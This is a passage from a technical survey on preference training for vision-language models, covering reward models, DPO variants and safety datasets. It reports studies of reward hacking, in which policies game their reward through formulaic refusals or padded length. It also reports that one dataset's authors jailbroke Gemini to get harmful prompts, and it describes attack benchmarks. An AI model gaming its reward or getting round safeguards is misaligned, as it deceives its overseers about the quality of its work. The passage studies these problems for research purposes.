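R1-Reward chose correctly on 71.9% of VL-RewardBench pairs, compared with 67.2% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Taking the majority of 15 verdicts raised this to 76.5%. On Multimodal RewardBench it scored 82.2%, about ten points above the best general-purpose models in the comparison. On that benchmark's general correctness task, it scored 77.5%, while GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored below 64%. Zhang and colleagues report little overlap between Multimodal RewardBench and their training data, so the result on that benchmark is the stronger of the two.

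These benchmarks test R1-Reward as a judge, but not how a policy would turn out after thousands of updates against its verdicts. A written verdict also takes far longer to produce than a single number, and a model that compares two answers needs several comparisons to rank a group for GRPO.

### A critic that also answers better

In *LLaVA-Critic-R1*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) applied a similar method to the 40,000 comparisons from LLaVA-Critic's training data. They removed GPT's written reasons and kept only the images, questions, answers and labels. Qwen2.5-VL-7B had to write its own reasons, and GRPO rewarded it for matching the label (90% of the reward) and for using the required format (10%).

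The model became a better judge, as expected, and its average on two reward benchmarks rose from 61.3 to 68.1. It also got better at answering questions, which this training did not include. Its score on MMMU, a test with university-level questions about images, rose from 50.6 to 55.2.

Wang and colleagues report an average relative gain of 5.7% over the base model, from 54.3 to 57.4 points. This average includes the two tests of judging; without them, the gain is about 2.8 points. They also report a score of 71.9 on MMMU, the best at the time for a model of this size. That version started from MiMo-VL, a stronger model that already scored 70.3, so training on comparisons added only 1.6 points.

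Part of the improvement comes from learning to think before answering. When Wang and colleagues rewarded only the format, the average on image reasoning rose from 42.1 to 43.9, while the average on perception and general questions fell from 58.6 to 57.4. Training on the comparisons as well brought the averages to 45.8 and 60.7. Deciding which of two descriptions better fits a picture seems to be useful practice in perception. Hallucination barely improved, with the MMHal-Bench score rising from 3.80 to 3.86. Question answering peaked at around step 350 of 400 and then declined.

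A model that can both answer and judge can also choose among its own answers. Wang and colleagues had such a model write 128 answers to each question and compare them in a knockout tournament, which takes 127 comparisons. Over five tests, this raised the average accuracy of the version built on Qwen2.5-VL from 54.9% to 64.0%, while picking the most common answer gave 58.3%. The reported gain of 13.8% is again relative, and is the average of 16.5% for this version and 11.1% for another built on a reasoning model. Judgement remains a large bottleneck, since the right answer was among the 128 for 93.9% of questions, although that figure is partly due to luck, as so many attempts will often hit the right answer to a multiple-choice question by chance.

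### When the score rises and the answers get worse

A reward model only approximates answer quality, and it is fitted to a limited set of answers. Training the policy to earn high rewards therefore favours answers that the reward model overrates as well as answers that are good. The policy's answers tend to improve early in training, but if training continues, the reward can keep rising while real quality falls. This is reward over-optimisation, and researchers often call the resulting behaviour reward hacking.

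In *CapRL++* (2026), Qwen2.5-VL-3B learned to write image captions with a copy of itself as the judge. The judge favoured long captions, and the policy learned to produce long passages only loosely connected to the image. A different reward model favoured captions that were too short. Training with either judge produced much less informative captions than the paper's own method did.

*CapRL* (2025) introduced that method, which scores a caption by how useful it is for answering questions about the image, without asking anyone to judge its quality. A text-only language model reads the caption and answers multiple-choice questions, such as what colour a frisbee is, and the reward is the share of correct answers. A caption loses points if it omits the frisbee or gets its colour wrong. But mentioning a cup of tea that isn't in the image doesn't lower the reward unless a question depends on it,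 so the method rewards completeness more directly than it penalises hallucination.

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, measured how reward and answer quality diverge during training. They trained Qwen3-VL models to answer harmless questions about images and refuse risky ones. Their crudest reward scored only the form of the output and strongly favoured refusals. A much larger model, Qwen3-VL-235B, judged the results but was not used in this training. With the 2B policy, the reward kept rising while the judge's average score fell to 0.98 points below the starting model's, on a ten-point scale. The judge classed 42.6% of the answers as reward hacking. The share was even higher among answers that earned more reward than the starting model's, so the training was creating new failures.

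A larger 32B policy was less prone to this, but 18.3% of its answers were still hacked, and the judge rated more than half of its answers worse than before. Basing the reward on a comparison with a reference answer helped more, reducing the 2B model's share of hacked answers to 25.5% and slightly raising its average quality. Adding a check for words that describe visual evidence raised the share to 27.7%, since a policy can include such words without using the image. In a separate experiment on charts, using a VLM to check the meaning of the evidence reduced hacking.

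The hacking rate also depended on the algorithm. In a stress test that awarded five points for one exact refusal phrase and deducted one for anything else, Yao and colleagues found hacking in 48–53% of answers with GRPO and 67–68% with RLOO, a related method that compares each answer with the average of the others. They didn't test PPO. Most of their rewards were simple rules, so we can't infer from these rates how often a trained reward model would fail. The judge was an AI model from the same family as the policies.

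It is worth tracking quality with a measure the policy isn't being trained against. A different critic, or people reading a small sample every few hundred steps, can reveal when that measure and the reward start to diverge. Average length is an easy warning sign to monitor, because these failures often involve answers getting longer or shorter. The best version of the model may come from well before the reward peaks.

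### When a reward model is worth its cost

A reward model is worth training when the policy will write many more answers than the budget allows the critic to judge. In FGAIF, ChatGPT and LLaVA-1.5 labelled 3,500 descriptions. The reward models then scored descriptions of 14,000 images over two passes, or about 28,000 descriptions if the policy wrote one per image in each pass, with no further calls to ChatGPT. The advantage is greater when the critic is a commercial model, and it grows with each extra round of training. A reward model is also useful if developers want scores for parts of an answer, or plan to pick the best of several answers after training. It can also use captions or reference answers that won't be available when people use the finished policy.

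If the critic's verdicts have already been collected and one or two rounds of training are enough, training directly on the preference pairs is the better starting point. It needs neither a reward model nor a value model, and the policy has no separate score to exploit, although the policy still learns the critic's mistakes. None of the experiments above trained the same policy on the same verdicts in both ways, so they don't show that reinforcement learning produces a more accurate model.

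A reward model may also be unnecessary where answers are easy to check. *CapRL* describes a recent shift in VLM training towards rewards that a program can verify, such as whether the final answer to a mathematics problem is correct. These rewards suit charts and exam questions better than open descriptions, and training on them can make a model a worse critic. In Wang and colleagues' tests, a version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B trained on questions with known answers averaged 57.2 on the two reward benchmarks, four points below the original. Developers who want one model to both answer and judge should therefore retest its judgement after such training. Wang and colleagues got the best balance by training on questions first and comparisons afterwards, which raised the average to 64.9.

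## Training directly on preference pairs with DPO

DPO trains the policy directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. For each pair, it compares how much the probabilities of the two answers have changed from those of the reference model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) developed the method in *Direct Preference Optimization* for text-only models of up to six billion parameters. In their experiments, it controlled the sentiment of generated text better than PPO and matched or beat PPO on summarisation and dialogue. Most projects that train VLMs on preferences have since adopted it. A weakness of using DPO with VLMs is that the policy can learn much of what separates chosen from rejected answers without using the image.

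### From a penalised reward to a loss on pairs

DPO starts from the same objective as reinforcement learning with a penalty, which is to maximise the average of *r*(*y*) − β log(*P*(*y*)/*Q*(*y*)) over the policy's answers. As before, *r* is the reward, *P* the policy, *Q* the reference model and β the strength of the penalty. For one image and prompt, the derivation takes four steps:

1. The objective has an exact solution, the policy *P*\*(*y*) = *Q*(*y*) exp(*r*(*y*)/β) / *Z*. The normalising term *Z* is the sum of *Q*(*y*) exp(*r*(*y*)/β) over all possible answers, and it makes the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting *P*\* into the objective turns it into β log *Z* minus β times the KL divergence between *P* and *P*\*. *Z* doesn't depend on *P*, and the divergence is smallest, at zero, when *P* equals *P*\*.
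2. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the best policy: *r*(*y*) = β log(*P*\*(*y*)/*Q*(*y*)) + β log *Z*.
3. The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards. Both answers in a pair have the same image and prompt, so they have the same β log *Z*, and it cancels. This is what makes the method practical, since nobody can add up a sum over every possible text.
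4. Putting the policy being trained in place of *P*\* gives the loss for a pair: −log σ(β log(*P*(chosen)/*Q*(chosen)) − β log(*P*(rejected)/*Q*(rejected))).

In the first step, β also determines how much a difference in reward changes the best policy. Suppose the reference model is equally likely to write two answers, and one has a reward 0.1 higher. The best policy writes that answer about 2.7 times as often as the other when β is 0.1, but only about 1.2 times as often when β is 0.5.

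The quantity β log(*P*(*y*)/*Q*(*y*)) is the implied reward of an answer. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, any reward function can be written in this form, apart from a constant for each prompt. The loss has no separate penalty term. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains that the penalty enters through the reference model. DPO matches reinforcement learning exactly only in theory, because the pairs cover a tiny fraction of the possible answers and the loss doesn't directly constrain the rest.

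### One pair worked through

In the photograph of the cat, suppose the chosen answer mentions only the cat and the plant, and the rejected answer adds a cup of tea. After some training, their log probabilities might look like this:

| Answer | Reference model | Policy | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen | −30 | −28 | +2 |
| Rejected | −40 | −43 | −3 |

The changes in log-probability are in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. A rise of 2 nats makes the chosen answer about 7.4 times as likely, and a fall of 3 makes the rejected one about a twentieth as likely. With β at 0.1, the implied rewards are 0.2 and −0.3, so the margin between them is 0.5 and the loss is −log σ(0.5) = 0.47. At the start of training, the policy and the reference model are identical, so the margin is 0 and the loss is −log 0.5 = 0.69. The chosen answer was already far more likely than the rejected one at that point,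 but the loss depends only on the changes.

The pair's weight in the next update has fallen from 0.5 to 0.38 because the policy now separates the two answers better. This weighting is important. When Rafailov and colleagues trained a model without it, only raising the probability of chosen answers and lowering that of rejected ones, the model responded to a summarisation prompt by repeating the word "when".

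### How the loss can fall without the image

The probabilities in the loss are conditional on the image, but the policy can also lower the loss by learning the recurring differences in style and length described earlier.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *mDPO*, used ordinary DPO to train Bunny-v1.0-3B, a small VLM from 2024, on 10,000 preference pairs from the Silkie dataset. They then repeated the training with all the images removed. On MMHal-Bench, the model trained without images did about as well as the one trained with them, or slightly better. They call this unconditional preference: the policy has learned to prefer certain text whatever the image shows.

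The experiment is strong evidence that the images added little in this case. But DPO with images had raised Bunny's score only from 2.11 to 2.28 out of 6, so there was little improvement to explain. Silkie's mix of answers from 12 models may also have made the problem worse.

The amount of data may also matter. Wang and colleagues found that more pairs didn't help ordinary DPO in the range they tried. In the Silkie project, Li and colleagues found that training on less than a fifth of their data barely changed Qwen-VL-Chat's performance, but training on more clearly improved it. The 10,000 pairs used for Bunny are well below that threshold, so the result may not hold for much larger datasets.

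### Comparing images as well as answers

To make the policy use the image, Wang and colleagues add a second comparison, in which the answer stays the same and the image changes. They pair the original image *m* with a damaged version *m*′, made by randomly cropping less than 20% of the original. For the chosen answer *y*, the extra loss is

−log σ(β log(*P*(*y* | *m*)/*Q*(*y* | *m*)) − β log(*P*(*y* | *m*′)/*Q*(*y* | *m*′)))

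where *P*(*y* | *m*) is the probability that the policy writes *y* when it receives image *m*.

If training makes the description of the cat 2 nats more likely regardless of the image, both implied rewards rise by 0.2, so the margin is still 0 and this loss stays at 0.69. The loss falls only if the description's log-probability rises more with the full photograph than with the crop, so a general preference for certain wording is no longer enough to lower it.

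The extra term doesn't strictly follow from the DPO derivation. *Z* depends on the image as well as the prompt, so it generally differs between *m* and *m*′ and doesn't cancel, but the method leaves *Z* out anyway. Whether the extra term helps is therefore an empirical question.

Ordinary DPO often makes the chosen answer less likely during training, a problem Wang and colleagues also address. In the worked example, the loss would also be 0.47 if the chosen answer had fallen by 5 nats and the rejected one by 10, although the policy would then be about 148 times less likely to write the chosen answer. They add a third term, the anchor, −log σ(β log(*P*(*y* | *m*)/*Q*(*y* | *m*)) − δ). With δ at 0, as in their main experiments, this term rises whenever the chosen answer becomes less likely.

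The full method, mDPO, adds the three losses together. The table shows the results for Bunny with each part removed in turn. The last column is the response-level rate.

| Training | MMHal-Bench score | MMHal-Bench answers with a hallucination (%) | Object HalBench answers with a hallucination (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.11 | 58 | 43.0 |
| DPO | 2.28 | 56 | 44.3 |
| DPO and anchor | 2.36 | 53 | 40.3 |
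| DPO and image comparison | 2.50 | 48 | 34.3 |
| All three (mDPO) | 2.96 | 42 | 27.0 |

The image comparison helps more than the anchor, and using both helps much more than the sum of their separate effects. Human raters judged mDPO's answers on MMHal-Bench to be as good as or better than ordinary DPO's in 89% of cases.

About half of mDPO's lead over DPO on MMHal-Bench comes from the 12 questions, out of 96, that contain a false assumption about the image. On these, Bunny scored 0.83 before training, 1.50 after DPO and 4.17 after mDPO. Ignoring the image does the most harm on this kind of question, so the result fits Wang and colleagues' explanation. On questions about object attributes, however, both methods lowered the score, from 3.92 to 3.25 with DPO and to 3.08 with mDPO.

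Bunny probably hallucinates less after mDPO partly because it mentions fewer objects. On AMBER, mDPO lowered the share of Bunny's answers with a hallucination from 64.9% to 37.7%, but object recall also fell, from 75.6% to 67.4%. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, mDPO lowered the hallucination rate from 34.7% to 24.5%, while recall rose slightly, from 51.8% to 52.4%.

The choice of damaged image greatly affects the hallucination rate. Bunny's rate on Object HalBench was 27.0% with the small crops, 32.3% with a standard set of image distortions, 33.7% with crops of 20–50%, and 40.7% with an unrelated photograph as the rejected image. An unrelated photograph is too easy because the policy can reject it based on the general subject alone. Mild distortions may leave the answer true. A useful rejected image resembles the original but no longer supports the answer.

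### Several rejected images, and newer base models

A single damaged image may teach the policy to notice only one kind of mismatch. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Importance Sampling for Multi-Negative Multimodal Direct Preference Optimization*, therefore compare each original image with three others, a method they call MISP-DPO. The loss uses the Plackett-Luce model, an extension of Bradley-Terry to more than two options. The probability that the original comes first is

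exp(*r*(*m*)) / (exp(*r*(*m*)) + exp(*r*(*m*₁)) + exp(*r*(*m*₂)) + exp(*r*(*m*₃)))

where each *r* is the implied reward of the same chosen answer with a different image. At the start all four are equal, so the probability is 1/4 and the loss is −log 0.25 = 1.39. The full loss adds the ordinary DPO comparison between two answers.

The researchers choose the three rejected images from the COCO collection. They use CLIP to represent each image together with the prompt as a vector, then calculate how each candidate differs from the original. A sparse autoencoder, a network that rebuilds its input from a few active components, breaks these differences down into features that might correspond to objects, colours or layout. The researchers favour images whose differences are large, hard for the autoencoder to rebuild, and unlike those of the images already selected. For a photograph of a fruit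 cake, the method picked different cakes, other food, and a scene in which the cake wasn't the main subject.

The training data are human preferences from the RLHF-V dataset, so the results test the loss and not the AI critic. The table compares LLaVA-1.5-7B, from 2023, with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, from 2025. The average change is relative to the same model before preference training and covers nine measures from five benchmarks.

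| Training | LLaVA-1.5: MMHal-Bench hallucination (%) | LLaVA-1.5: average change (%) | Qwen2.5-VL: MMHal-Bench hallucination (%) | Qwen2.5-VL: average change (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.0 | – | 18.1 | – |
| DPO | 37.5 | +21.1 | 11.5 | +3.9 |
| mDPO | 49.8 | +0.2 | 14.9 | −1.2 |
| Three random images | 36.5 | +22.2 | 16.7 | −0.4 |
| MISP-DPO | 32.3 | +30.1 | 11.5 | +5.4 |

The 30.1% average exaggerates the gain on LLaVA-1.5, because more than a third of it comes from a single accuracy measure on HallusionBench, a test of visual and factual errors. That score doubled from a low base, rising from 12.3% to 24.8%. Most of the improvement also comes from ordinary DPO, and adding three random images contributes almost nothing more.

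On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, about three quarters of MISP-DPO's average gain comes from a lower hallucination rate on MMHal-Bench, where ordinary DPO did equally well. The benchmark has 96 questions, so the drop from 18.1% to 11.5% is about six answers. MISP-DPO had a clearer advantage on the smaller Qwen2.5-VL-3B, where it lowered the rate from 22.3% to 13.5%, while DPO lowered it to 18.8%. Nam and Jeong's experiments showed a similar pattern of smaller gains on newer models, which start with fewer errors to correct.

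The low scores for mDPO contradict Wang and colleagues' finding that it beats ordinary DPO. One possible reason is that the researchers trained mDPO with its original β of 0.1, while their own method did best on MMHal-Bench with values between 0.45 and 0.75, and worse at 0.1. Another possible reason is that the answers in an RLHF-V pair differ mainly in the corrected passages, so ordinary DPO may need less help to focus on the image.

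Using more than three rejected images didn't help, and using five made the results on HallusionBench worse. Selecting the images carefully made only a modest difference on Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Replacing one of the three selected images with one generated by a diffusion model raised the MMHal-Bench score from 5.05 to 5.12, but it also raised the hallucination rate from 11.5% to 12.5%, which amounts to one more hallucinated answer.

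### Training once on a fixed dataset

Silkie is a model trained with ordinary DPO on a large set of AI verdicts. To make it, Li and colleagues collected and scored the answers in VLFeedback once, then trained Qwen-VL-Chat, a 2023 model, on the resulting pairs for three epochs, or passes through the data. They updated only a small set of added parameters. Each training run took less than 20 hours on 16 A100 processors.

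Silkie's scores rose on all six benchmarks in the main comparison. On MME, its perception score rose by about 100 points and its cognition score from 362.5 to 397.1. On the two reasoning tests, it went from 40.0 to 42.5 on MathVista and from 35.9 to 37.4 on MMMU. By task, the gains were clearest in reading text, recognising artworks, translating, and reasoning about code, and smaller in recognising colours and positions.

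The effect on hallucination was less clear. The MMHal-Bench score rose only from 2.89 to 3.02, although the average answer also grew from 22.3 to 27.3 words, which gave the model more chances to make mistakes. In figures compiled by Wang and colleagues, the share of MMHal-Bench answers with a hallucination fell from 43% to 41%, a difference of about two answers. The drop on Object HalBench was larger, from 36.0% to 25.3%.

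The controls described earlier, in which the longest answer or GPT-4V's answer always won, help show where the gains came from. The table adds their MM-Vet scores and compares the controls with plain imitation of GPT-4V.

| Training of Qwen-VL-Chat | MME perception | MM-Vet |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1439.1 | 45.7 |
| DPO, longest answer chosen | 1333.5 | 46.8 |
| DPO, GPT-4V's answer chosen | 1210.0 | 45.9 |
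| Imitation of GPT-4V's answers | 1582.5 | 50.7 |
| DPO on the critic's scores (Silkie) | 1539.6 | 49.9 |

MME questions require a yes or no, but the model trained to prefer GPT-4V's answers tended to write detailed replies. Its low MME score therefore partly reflects the wrong answer format, not only worse perception. Its MM-Vet score stayed at the original level, which supports this reading but also shows that preferring GPT-4V's answers taught the model little of value. The model trained on the longest answers overfitted badly, with a much higher loss on new pairs than on its training pairs.

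Imitating GPT-4V's answers beat DPO on both measures in the table, but it lowered the model's scores on MathVista and MMMU, while DPO raised both.

One epoch of training on the same data also helped two versions of LLaVA-NeXT (2024), one built on the language model Mistral and the other on Vicuna. MMHal-Bench scores rose from 2.98 to 3.31 for the Mistral version and from 2.67 to 2.97 for the Vicuna version. On MM-Vet, the Mistral version barely changed (43.8 to 44.2), but the Vicuna version rose from 38.2 to 44.1. Both scored slightly lower on MMMU.

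### Collecting fresh answers in every round

A fixed dataset of preference pairs becomes less relevant as training changes the policy. Suppose LLaVA-1.5's initial answers often mention a cup of tea that isn't in the image. Once the model has learned to leave the cup out, further training on pairs that differ over the cup improves it little. It may still get a cat's colour wrong, or make a new mistake in a sentence it wouldn't have written before, and the old pairs may not cover either error.

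In RLAIF-V, Yu and colleagues therefore collect new answers as the policy changes. In each of the four rounds, they use the claim-by-claim check to build preference pairs from the current policy's answers, then train that policy on the pairs using DPO for four epochs with β = 0.1. The resulting model generates the answers for the next round.

Four rounds use at most 32,000 preference pairs, less than a tenth of the number in VLFeedback. The total computing time was 432 processor-hours, nearly 90% of which was spent writing and checking answers. Silkie's training took at most 320 processor-hours, excluding the time spent producing and scoring answers.

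| Measure | LLaVA-1.5-7B | After four rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Object HalBench, answers with a hallucination (%) | 54.5 | 10.5 |
| Object HalBench, false object mentions (%) | 27.8 | 5.2 |
| MHumanEval, answers with a hallucination (%) | 67.1 | 44.5 |
| MMHal-Bench, answers with a hallucination (%) | 63.5 | 32.3 |
| AMBER yes-or-no questions, accuracy (%) | 73.5 | 76.8 |
| MMStar, general ability | 33.3 | 35.4 |

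The response-level rate on Object HalBench fell by 81%, but the rate on MHumanEval, which covers more than invented objects, fell by only 34%. The training evidently reduced invented objects more than other errors. The small rise on AMBER's yes-or-no questions suggests that the policy became more careful in its descriptions without becoming much better at perceiving the image.

Yang and colleagues argued that DPO needs errors the policy actually makes and good answers it could already write, and each new round supplies both. The fall to 10.5% doesn't isolate their effect, because each round also adds new prompts. A direct test would have the original policy answer all 16,000 prompts at once, then train it on the same number of pairs.

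Each round of training probably helps less than the one before. As the policy improves, more of its answers will have no rejected claims, and two such answers tie, so they yield no preference pair. The remaining pairs depend increasingly on the critic's ability to detect subtle errors and on the critic's own mistakes.

### Choosing the best of several answers

The implied reward can also be used after training to choose between answers. For an answer of *T* tokens, it is β times the sum over all tokens of log(*P*(token)/*Q*(token)), where each probability depends on the image, the prompt and the tokens before it. An answer scores highly if DPO has made it more likely. In best-of-*N* selection, the model writes *N* answers to the same image and prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. Scores for different images or prompts can't be compared, because the implied reward leaves out β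 log *Z*, which varies with the image and prompt.

The raw sum depends on length. Suppose answer A has 20 tokens with an average log ratio of −0.05, and answer B has 60 tokens with an average of −0.03. Their sums are −1.0 and −1.8, so A scores higher, although B has the higher average. With positive averages, the sum would tend to favour longer answers. Yu and colleagues divide the sum by *T*, which ranks B above A. This removed the preference for short answers that they had measured in RLAIF-V 12B's scores, but introduced a smaller preference for long ones.

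Selecting from 32 samples per prompt lowered RLAIF-V 7B's hallucination rate from 10.5% to 6.8% on Object HalBench, from 44.5% to 39.7% on MHumanEval and from 32.3% to 28.1% on MMHal-Bench. On the larger part of RefoMB, the researchers' own benchmark, the model's win rate against GPT-4V rose from 44.4% to 48.7% for trustworthiness, but only from 18.2% to 18.8% for overall quality.

Yu and colleagues also used RLAIF-V 12B's scores to choose among answers by LLaVA-1.5-7B or Qwen-VL-Chat, and hallucination fell for both. Choosing the most probable answer under either RLAIF-V 12B or the model it started from worked less well. Probability alone favours common phrasing. The scores use the ratio of RLAIF-V 12B's probability to the reference model's, which largely cancels out this bias and leaves what the preference training changed.

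Selecting one answer from 32 improves results but takes a lot of compute for everyday use, because the model has to write all 32 and both the trained and the reference model have to process each one. Selection therefore suits tasks where accuracy matters more than speed, such as writing descriptions for a new training set.

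## Using AI feedback for safety, reasoning and video

Most of the critics described so far check for statements that the image doesn't support. This doesn't help much when someone photographs a lock and asks how to open it without the key. Accurate instructions and a refusal both contain no false claims, so both would score 0 under RLAIF-V's count of rejected claims and produce no preference pair. Reasoning is a different problem because a model can reach the right answer through wrong steps. With video, the critic often judges from a written description instead of the footage.

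### Safety data in VLFeedback

VLFeedback includes an ethics score, but averaging it with the other scores can cancel it out. Suppose GPT-4V gives a response with harmful instructions 5 for helpfulness, 5 for faithfulness and 1 for ethics, and gives a refusal 1, 5 and 5. Both average 3.67, so the pair is a tie and drops out of the data.

Only 2,127 of the dataset's 82,385 prompts (about 2.6%) are red-teaming prompts. Li and colleagues found that DPO on the whole dataset made no significant difference to safety, which they attribute to the scarcity of these prompts. They then trained Qwen-VL-Chat on the red-teaming subset alone and tested it on RTVLM, a red-teaming benchmark where higher scores mean safer responses.

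| RTVLM test | Before training | After training on the subset |
|---|---|---|
| Politics | 6.89 | 7.24 |
| Race | 6.38 | 7.89 |
| Reading CAPTCHAs | 7.44 | 8.31 |
| Jailbreaks | 2.14 | 5.31 |
| Average | 5.71 | 7.19 |

Jailbreaks, which are attempts to get around a model's refusals, account for more than half of the gain, but the trained model still resisted them less well than LLaVA-1.5 did without preference training (7.14). The training prompts came from another part of the same benchmark, so the improvement may not extend to other kinds of attack.

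The perception score on MME rose slightly, from 1439 to 1451, which suggests that general ability did not suffer. But MME consists of yes-or-no questions about ordinary pictures, so it doesn't measure whether the model now refuses harmless requests that only look sensitive.

Training a model to hallucinate less doesn't necessarily make it safer. In the same tests, LLaVA-RLHF averaged 5.28, while the model it started from averaged 6.26.

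### A dataset built for safety

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *SPA-VL*, built a much larger set of safety preferences with an automated procedure:

1. They searched a web image collection for pictures related to 53 kinds of harm.
2. Google's Gemini models wrote an easy question about each picture, then turned it into a harder question and a statement. Gemini normally avoids writing harmful text, so the researchers used a jailbreak to get the harder prompts.
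3. Twelve VLMs supplied answers. The researchers used a safety classifier, MD-Judge, to group the models by how safe their answers were, and drew the two answers for each prompt from different groups.
4. GPT-4V chose the better answer for harmlessness and helpfulness, judging each pair in both orders.

The training set has 93,258 pairs. MD-Judge rated 42.2% of the rejected answers unsafe, but also 11.7% of the chosen ones. When both answers are harmful, the less harmful one can still be chosen, and DPO then makes the model more likely to produce it.

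People agreed with GPT-4V on 94% to 98% of the pairs they checked, depending on the type of prompt. Agreement on VLFeedback's red-teaming prompts was only 71%. The third step probably explains much of the difference, since it favours pairs in which one answer is clearly safer.

The researchers trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on these preferences with both DPO and PPO. Few studies in this area compare the two. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded on MM-SafetyBench, which combines harmful questions with images, and the score on HelpEval, a helpfulness test graded by GPT-4. Before this training, 20.5% of the attacks succeeded.

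| Training pairs | Successful attacks, DPO (%) | Successful attacks, PPO (%) | HelpEval, DPO | HelpEval, PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 4.5 | 10.3 | 42.9 | 48.5 |
| 10,000 | 2.5 | 4.3 | 40.9 | 67.6 |
| 30,000 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 45.7 | 52.1 |
| 90,000 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 50.6 | 71.0 |

DPO made the model safe with fewer pairs, while PPO left it more helpful at each of these dataset sizes. The PPO helpfulness scores vary too much to give a precise estimate of that advantage. Nearly all of the safety gain came from the first 30,000 pairs.

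Mixing answers from different models seems useful here, although it can teach a policy irrelevant differences in style. Using DPO and about 10,000 pairs, Zhang and colleagues compared training on answers from the three safest models, the five least safe, and all 12. They attacked the trained models with harmful text prompts that ended with an instruction to begin by agreeing. The attack succeeded 65.4% of the time after training on the safe group, 60.8% after the unsafe group and 6.5% after all 12. They suggest that the safe group has too few bad answers to learn from and the unsafe group too few good ones. They didn't test pairs sampled from the policy itself, so the result doesn't show that mixing models is better than using on-policy data.

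Training the connector along with the language model also helped against harmful images. With DPO on 30,000 pairs, it cut the attack success rate on MM-SafetyBench from 1.6% to 0.6%, but hardly changed the results on text-only attacks. The model may need to adjust how it processes images to detect the danger.

### The cost of refusing too much

A model that refuses every request would pass all these attack tests, so developers also need to measure over-refusal, the share of harmless requests that a model turns down. In a typical case, a model might refuse to write an article condemning domestic violence because the accompanying picture is disturbing.

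One way to reduce the conflict between safety and helpfulness is to label them separately. The BeaverTails-V dataset, introduced in *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), does this using human feedback. *Priority-Preserving Advantage Aggregation for Multi-Reward Policy Optimization* (2026) describes it as about 30,000 training pairs in 20 safety categories, with graded scores for the answers and a severity level for each image. *Safe RLHF-V* uses constrained optimisation to balance the two aims and reports improvements of 34.2% in safety and 34.3% in helpfulness.

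Even with separate labels, the model doesn't learn when the image should change its decision. *ContraSafe-VL* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by pairing one question with two images. For example, one question is how to configure "these attachments" to shoot a group of people from a long distance. If the image shows a camera, the question is about photography, but if it shows a rifle, the model should refuse.

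An image-editing model made the second image in each pair, sometimes adding the danger and sometimes removing it, so that traces of editing wouldn't reveal the right response. Three AI judges voted on the safety of each version, and the researchers kept 10,115 pairs in which one version was safe and the other unsafe. The full dataset has 53,101 prompts. Training combines ordinary DPO with an image comparison like mDPO's, except that the rejected image is the version with the opposite safety judgement rather than a damaged copy.

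For the ordinary pairs, nine VLMs answered each prompt, and two reward models trained on AI verdicts scored the answers for harmlessness and helpfulness. The researchers put both scores on a common scale, then usually weighted harmlessness at 0.8 and helpfulness at 0.2. For example, a refusal scoring 1 for harmlessness and −1.5 for helpfulness would total 0.5. It would rank below a safe, useful answer scoring 0.8 and 1, which would total 0.84, but above a detailed, harmful answer scoring −2 and 1.5, which would total −1.3.

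The older datasets seem to depend much less on the image. When an AI judge rated the safety of prompts from 1 to 5, adding the image changed the average rating by 0.16 for SPA-VL and 0.21 for BeaverTails-V. In the contrastive pairs, the average ratings with the safe and unsafe images differed by 1.75 points. Increases and decreases may have partly cancelled out in the averages, but the small changes still suggest that a model could learn much of its behaviour on the older datasets from the text alone.

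Wu and colleagues compared several datasets on three newer models, starting each run from a model already trained to imitate answers from ContraSafe-VL. The table shows the average share of answers judged harmless across eight safety benchmarks.

| Training | Qwen2-VL-7B (%) | InternVL3.5-8B (%) | Qwen3-VL-8B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.5 | 80.8 | 92.0 |
| Imitation only | 87.1 | 89.0 | 90.5 |
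| Imitation, then SPA-VL | 93.8 | 94.6 | 95.3 |
| Imitation, then BeaverTails-V | 93.7 | 96.1 | 94.8 |
| Imitation, then ContraSafe-VL | 96.9 | 96.9 | 96.4 |

The newest model, Qwen3-VL-8B, had the least room to improve, and training it by imitation alone made it slightly less safe. ContraSafe-VL gave the best results every time, but SingGuard-8B, one of the three judges that labelled its prompts, also graded the answers. That could favour models trained on SingGuard-8B's judgements.

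On Qwen2-VL-7B, over-refusal rose and then fell as the amount of data grew, while safety kept improving. Over-refusal averaged 4.1% with 1,000 examples, 8.9% with 20,000 and 6.3% with the full dataset, and the corresponding safety scores were 87.9%, 95.9% and 96.9%. Removing the contrastive images, or replacing them with random crops, gave a worse balance between safety and over-refusal.

Telling a model to be careful can cause more over-refusal than fine-tuning it for safety. *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that placing a safety instruction before the conversation made Qwen3-VL refuse 40.3% of the harmless requests on MOSSBench. Fine-tuning for safety raised over-refusal only modestly and kept it below that level.

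### Training the answering model and the critic together

Zou, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reward Scoring*, propose a method called PrefMind, which tries to teach a model why one answer is better as well as which one. It trains two copies of Qwen3-VL, a generator and a critic, on 39,369 pairs with human labels. About 30,000 concern helpfulness and the rest, from BeaverTails-V, concern safety. For each pair, training goes through these steps:

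1. The critic compares the two answers, explains its reasoning and picks one.
2. The generator reads the explanation but not the pick, then gives its own explanation and verdict.
3. The critic reads the generator's explanation and judges again.
4. If the generator's verdict and the critic's second verdict both match the human label, the generator writes an improved version of the preferred answer.
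5. The critic compares the new answer with the old one, without being told which is which. Its choice determines the generator's reward for writing.

A correct verdict earns 1 point and an incorrect one loses 1. If the discussion corrects the critic's first mistake, the critic's second verdict earns an extra 0.5 points, and so does a correct verdict from the generator. If the critic abandons a correct verdict, it loses an extra point. The system returns some failed pairs to later batches, and both models learn from their own current outputs.

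Human labels therefore control the discussion, while AI feedback judges the new answers. The results below compare PrefMind with DPO and GRPO on the same data. SIUO tests requests whose text and image are each harmless alone but risky together. It measures the share of answers that are safe, the share that are effective, and the share that are both.

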